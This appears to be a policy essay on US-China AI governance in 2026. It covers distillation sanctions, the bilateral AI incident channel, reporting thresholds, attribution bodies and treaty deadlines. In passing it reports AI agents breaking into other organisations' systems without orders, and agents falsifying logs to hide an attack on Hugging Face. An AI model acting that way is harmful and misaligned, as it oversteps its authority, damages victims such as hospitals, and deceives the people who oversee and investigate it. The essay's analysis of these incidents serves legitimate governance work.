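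On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, one of its investors and three related entities under a US law that requires penalties for significant theft of trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China's Commerce Ministry called the move "egregious" and promised "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, and it did not defend copying a former employer's files as common practice.

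An American court established the facts in Ding's case and applied a clear rule, but the United States still went on to impose sanctions. Because the court was not a shared institution, the case does not test whether such institutions reduce escalation. It does suggest that a ruling may make the next hostile step easier to justify, particularly when a law requires the government to respond.

### How far the dispute climbed

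The distillation dispute has stayed around the first two rungs of the escalation ladder. Both governments protested, and the United States publicly named six companies. US agencies alleged that Beijing was probably aware of the copying and tacitly encouraged it, but they did not allege that the Chinese state had directed it. Sanctions would be the third rung, and Bessent has so far only threatened them. Washington has been willing to use the Entity List. In March 2025 it added more than 50 companies based in China, mostly on military grounds, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

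It would be guesswork to count the chip rule of November 2026 as punishment for copying. The rule hurts Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad and expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all of that computing power. The White House official who accused Moonshot of copying had also complained about its chips. But the rule's stated purpose was to close a gap in export controls, and it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil anything.

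President Trump and President Xi met in late September, about two weeks after the advisory. The dispute over distillation was in a lull at the time, but probably not mainly because of the summit. Bessent had already gone two months without carrying out his threat. The upcoming meeting might explain that delay, but American officials did not stay quiet before other meetings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) pointed out that the White House published its April memo just before Trump's trip to Beijing. The Commerce Department issued the chip rule three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The sanctions over Ding also came less than a month after the September summit.

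Washington had other reasons to hold back. Nearly 200 American start-ups had urged it not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, according to Chen and Li. The AI companies' own defences were also slowing Chinese developers without the government having to risk the trade truce.

Beijing, at least, treated what the leaders had agreed as a standard that Washington could violate. Its Commerce Ministry complained that the chip rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The two governments have no institution they can ask to decide whether the rule departed from that consensus.

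## The US-China incident channel and proposals for stronger bodies

On 25 September 2026, as Xi ended a state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. These cover notification and consultation, which require the least of a government. Researchers have proposed bodies that would do more, and the hard question for each is where it would get its facts.

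### What the two governments agreed

The American text is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which came out late that evening. According to the lines quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and had agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

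China's foreign ministry published its own list of eight outcomes, according to Business Standard's *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026). The list includes the same two items under other names, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives as a "China-U.S. AI dialogue" and a communication channel for "AI-related incidents".

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, since he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the wording the Americans had adopted, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, so a government that wanted to keep an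 accident quiet could argue that an ordinary agent had caused it and that it was not an "SI incident". Trump clearly doesn't intend the narrower sense, but a one-line definition would rule out that argument.

The channel also has larger gaps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has said who will staff it, whether a government must answer a question it receives, or how soon.

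The US and China may also end up with two lines of communication, because their militaries agreed, separately from the eight outcomes, to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an unknown agent broke into a military supplier's network, officials would have to choose a line before they knew whether the break-in was an accident or an attack.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

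At the May 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation kept returning to export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two sides talked past each other because they had different goals. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage the risks of a technology, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier talks on climate.

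No further official dialogue on AI took place for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given the speed of AI development and the number of incidents. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By July, officials were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

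*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official US-China talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The two teams instead discussed AI during their trade consultations in New York, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the teams discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

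A drawback of giving the job to the Treasury is that a Chinese official who reports an accident is also informing the people who impose sanctions. Bessent had threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies over distillation. But as a cabinet member, he can reach the president quickly. The longer-term worry is whether anyone below him can do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless leaders have agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, their endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

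Suspicion on both sides is another obstacle. Trump told reporters after the September summit that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan.

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, Sputnik reported. He also said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

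Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The American government did not immediately publish its own.

The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen,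 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had already said in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to extend that principle to other major operations, but neither side has announced a way to check it.

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The two leaders discussed AI, and The Korea Times had read the American fact sheet as probably referring to their meeting, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session between officials. By contrast, Ng reported that China's Commerce Ministry publicly confirmed the Board of Trade's first meeting within a week and said that a working group on agriculture would follow. Officials would probably also have mentioned a first proper round on AI if they had held one. The public record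 is consistent with the leaders' conversation having taken the place of the round.

There is also no public sign that the channel has opened, or that either government used it over the Artex intrusions. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Other experts would have considered an exchange of information about recent incidents a success for November. There is no public record that such an exchange took place.

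### Which incidents to report

A government can only share incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need a common threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the system.

Experts already differ on the threshold for using the channel. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

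Suppose 1,000 AI incidents a year cross from one country to the other, and ten are serious. With a low reporting threshold, officials report nine of the serious incidents and 10% of the others. That makes 108 warnings a year, or about two a week. Only about 8% of them concern serious incidents, so the people receiving them may stop reading them closely. With a higher threshold, officials report seven of the serious incidents and 1% of the others. That makes about 17 warnings, of which about 41% concern serious incidents, but three serious incidents go unreported instead of one.

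This trade-off is easier with more than two possible outcomes. Gomez and colleagues (2026) sorted ten incidents into those to refer upward, those that deserve only an alert, and those to discard. An incident channel could sort incidents in a similar way, using three questions in order. Did the incident reach the other country? Would a warning help the other government limit the harm or avoid mistaking an accident for an attack? Is the harm serious or still going on? A "no" to either of the first two questions would end the matter, and a "yes" to all three would send it to senior officials.

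| Incident, if it involved the United States and China | Reached the other country? | Would a warning help? | Serious or continuing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a health statistics portal | Yes | Yes | No | Alert |
| An agent accidentally shuts down hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refer upward |
| A company copies a model through false accounts | Yes | No | – | Discard |
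| An agent attacks a company in its own country | No | – | – | Discard |

"Discard" means only that the incident channel is the wrong place for a case. The trade talks would be a better place for copied models. Officials would also have to reopen some cases, since a company may not discover a breach until weeks later, as happened to OpenAI in the Medicare case.

The questions work less well for deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution counts as a second category of incident alongside accidents in AI research. A government could usefully warn its rival about criminals it had spotted, but it won't report an operation it ordered itself. The victim could use the channel to ask about such an operation, but would then need some way to judge the answer. Sisson thinks communication about incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure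 should reach the leaders quickly, whatever the cause.

### Who should investigate

RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed an international consortium of experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. It would investigate major cyber incidents at the victim's request and publish its findings. States would not be formal members, because their presence could make the findings look political. The international lawyers Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt examined the idea of an attribution mechanism in 2020 and, unlike RAND, saw a place for states as members.

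States can contribute intelligence that private experts lack, and a government that helped create a body may find it harder to dismiss its conclusions. But member states can obstruct the body's work, as Russia did when it ended the first Syrian investigation. Whether to include states depends partly on how much damage a biased member can do.

If five neutral experts decide by majority vote and each is independently right 80% of the time, the panel is right 94% of the time. If each of the two disputing governments instead appoints one member who always takes its side, those two votes cancel out, and the three neutral members still reach the right decision 90% of the time. But if one government has two loyal members and the other has one, the panel clears the second government only 64% of the time when it is innocent, because both neutral members have to get it right. An even balance therefore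 matters more than keeping every partisan out, provided that members can't block a case or withhold the evidence.

AI makes RAND's solution harder to apply. Technology companies were victims or witnesses in most of the intrusions people had in mind in 2017, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have had to admit that their own agents broke into other organisations' systems. An inquiry needs the companies' logs, but they could hardly help judge their own cases. In addition, neither Beijing nor Washington would have much reason to regard a panel full of the other country's companies as stateless.

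As a compromise, states could agree in advance on a list of experts and a duty to preserve evidence, then let the experts decide which cases to investigate. A government could still reject the findings, but it could not stop an investigation once it had begun. That restriction would make it hard to get the United States and China to agree, because they would have to accept investigations before knowing whom the findings would embarrass.

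### Deadlines and a council

A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that brings superintelligence closer. Under Article XI, a state that receives a concern has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify the matter, after which an Executive Council may act.

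The treaty mainly covers compliance with limits on AI development, so most intrusions would fall outside it. Governments could still use its timetable for an incident channel, where nobody currently has to reply.

A government's failure to reply by a deadline can be evidence of guilt. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the suspected state ordered an intrusion. If a guilty government would miss the deadline 40% of the time and an innocent one only 10%, a missed deadline raises the probability of guilt to 80%. But an innocent government may be unable to answer in time because the company responsible has not yet recognised that the agent is its own. If innocent governments also miss the deadline 40% of the time, the probability stays at 50%. A guilty government can also meet any deadline by denying involvement.

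Two incidents from 2026 show that the usefulness of a five-day response deadline depends on when someone notices the incident. OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, so the deadline would have been just long enough if a government had asked on the day of the announcement. In the Medicare case, Australia hadn't noticed the breach, so it would not have sent the request that starts the five-day period.

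A deadline may also affect the victim. Leaders who have publicly given the other side five days have a reason to resist calls for immediate retaliation, but once the five days are up, the deadline becomes a reason to act.

### What the United Nations can offer

In July 2025 UN members agreed to create a permanent forum on information security, the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary working groups. It gives all states a place to discuss cyber threats, voluntary norms, how international law applies, and how to help countries with weaker defences. Governments can also use a UN directory of diplomatic and technical contacts when a serious incident seems to come from another country.

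The directory could help a small country that has no hotline to Washington or Beijing. But the Mechanism has no investigators and no power to rule on who was responsible. Its members decide by consensus, so any government that feared such a power could block it.

The UN has started separate talks on AI, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that all 193 members took part in the first session, in Geneva in 2026, which was informed by a report from a new scientific panel. Neither the dialogue nor the panel investigates individual incidents. The panel might still be useful in a dispute if it had already established that AI agents sometimes break into systems without orders. If the accused state then said that this had happened, the victim's government would have a reason beyond the accused's word to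 take the explanation seriously.

### One intrusion, three procedures

In a hypothetical incident, an agent in an American company's training run breaks into the computer network of several Chinese hospitals while looking for data, though nobody told it to. Six hours later, the hospitals lose access to their patient records. Within 10 hours of the break-in, Chinese investigators have traced the traffic to rented servers in the United States and found hundreds of coordinated sessions. The company takes seven days from the break-in to discover that the agents are its own, about as long as OpenAI took in July.

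The table compares the channel with an attribution body and the draft treaty, assuming that the two countries had accepted all three and extended the treaty's timetable to cover intrusions.

| Time since the break-in | Incident channel | Attribution body | Draft treaty's timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 10 | China asks whose agents these are | The hospitals request an inquiry | China files a formal concern |
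| Hour 12 | American officials don't know, and need not reply | The body considers whether to take the case | The United States has 34 hours left to acknowledge |
| Hour 46 | Still no duty to reply | Experts examine the hospitals' servers, if China allows it | Acknowledgement is due |
| Hour 130 | Still no duty to reply | Experts need logs but don't know which company to ask | Clarification is due, if the five days began with the request |
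| Hour 166 | Still no duty to reply | The search continues | Clarification is due, if the five days began with the acknowledgement |
| Hour 168 | The United States can explain, if the company tells it | Experts can start checking the company's logs | The council may already have acted |

The channel stalls within two hours of the first message. American officials could honestly reply that they know nothing, but would have no agreed way to find out more. An attribution body would make progress on the Chinese side but could go no further without company records. The treaty's deadlines still apply, but even on the more generous reading, the clarification is due two hours before anyone has the facts. If Washington had told the council that it found no evidence of American involvement, it would have to withdraw the statement almost immediately.

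The result would change if American companies had to search their logs within a day of a government request for passages from the copied hospital records. An answer might then arrive around hour 34, before the acknowledgement was even due. Triolo's point about domestic reporting therefore matters, because the same rule would improve all three procedures and each country could adopt it without the other's consent.

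A quick search might still miss something. VOA reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Companies would need to keep copies of logs that their agents can't alter, and someone outside the company might have to check those copies before China believed the explanation.

Now suppose an American intelligence service had ordered the same intrusion. Washington could deny it at hour 12, acknowledge the concern by hour 46 and send a polished clarification well before the deadline. Judged only on punctuality, it would look more cooperative than the innocent government that was still searching. Deadlines help get a reply out of a slow bureaucracy, but they are a poor way to tell who is guilty, so investigators would still have to examine what the reply contains.

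### Objections to stronger bodies

RAND proposed addressing the problem of secret evidence by relying on evidence and methods that other experts could review after publication. That could work better for accidents, which a company's logs may explain, than for espionage, where the best proof may be an intercepted order. Secrecy is a concern even for a simple alert line. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

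The accused state may also refuse to cooperate. RAND's consortium could start with the victim's evidence, and the draft treaty would let its council act after the deadlines had passed. Either process could therefore continue, but without the missing logs. A council might decide that refusal justified a penalty, but it would have little leverage over the United States or China.

An inquiry could reduce delay, if not eliminate it, by publishing what it knew after two days, for example that the traffic came from certain servers and that nobody had yet identified the operator. This would make it harder for politicians to claim more than investigators knew, but people might keep believing the first version after later evidence had overturned it.

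Leaders may also avoid these bodies because they fear a public finding would force them to act. RAND would have left punishment to governments, but voters and the press could still pressure them to respond. The incident channel avoids this problem because it makes no findings, which may help explain why Washington and Beijing accepted it.

But leaders don't fully control accusations now, since a company can make one publicly, as Anthropic did. If companies first took their evidence to a panel both countries had agreed on, officials would have some time to examine it before an accusation became public. Companies would have to accept the delay, and other potential victims would need a warning in the meantime.
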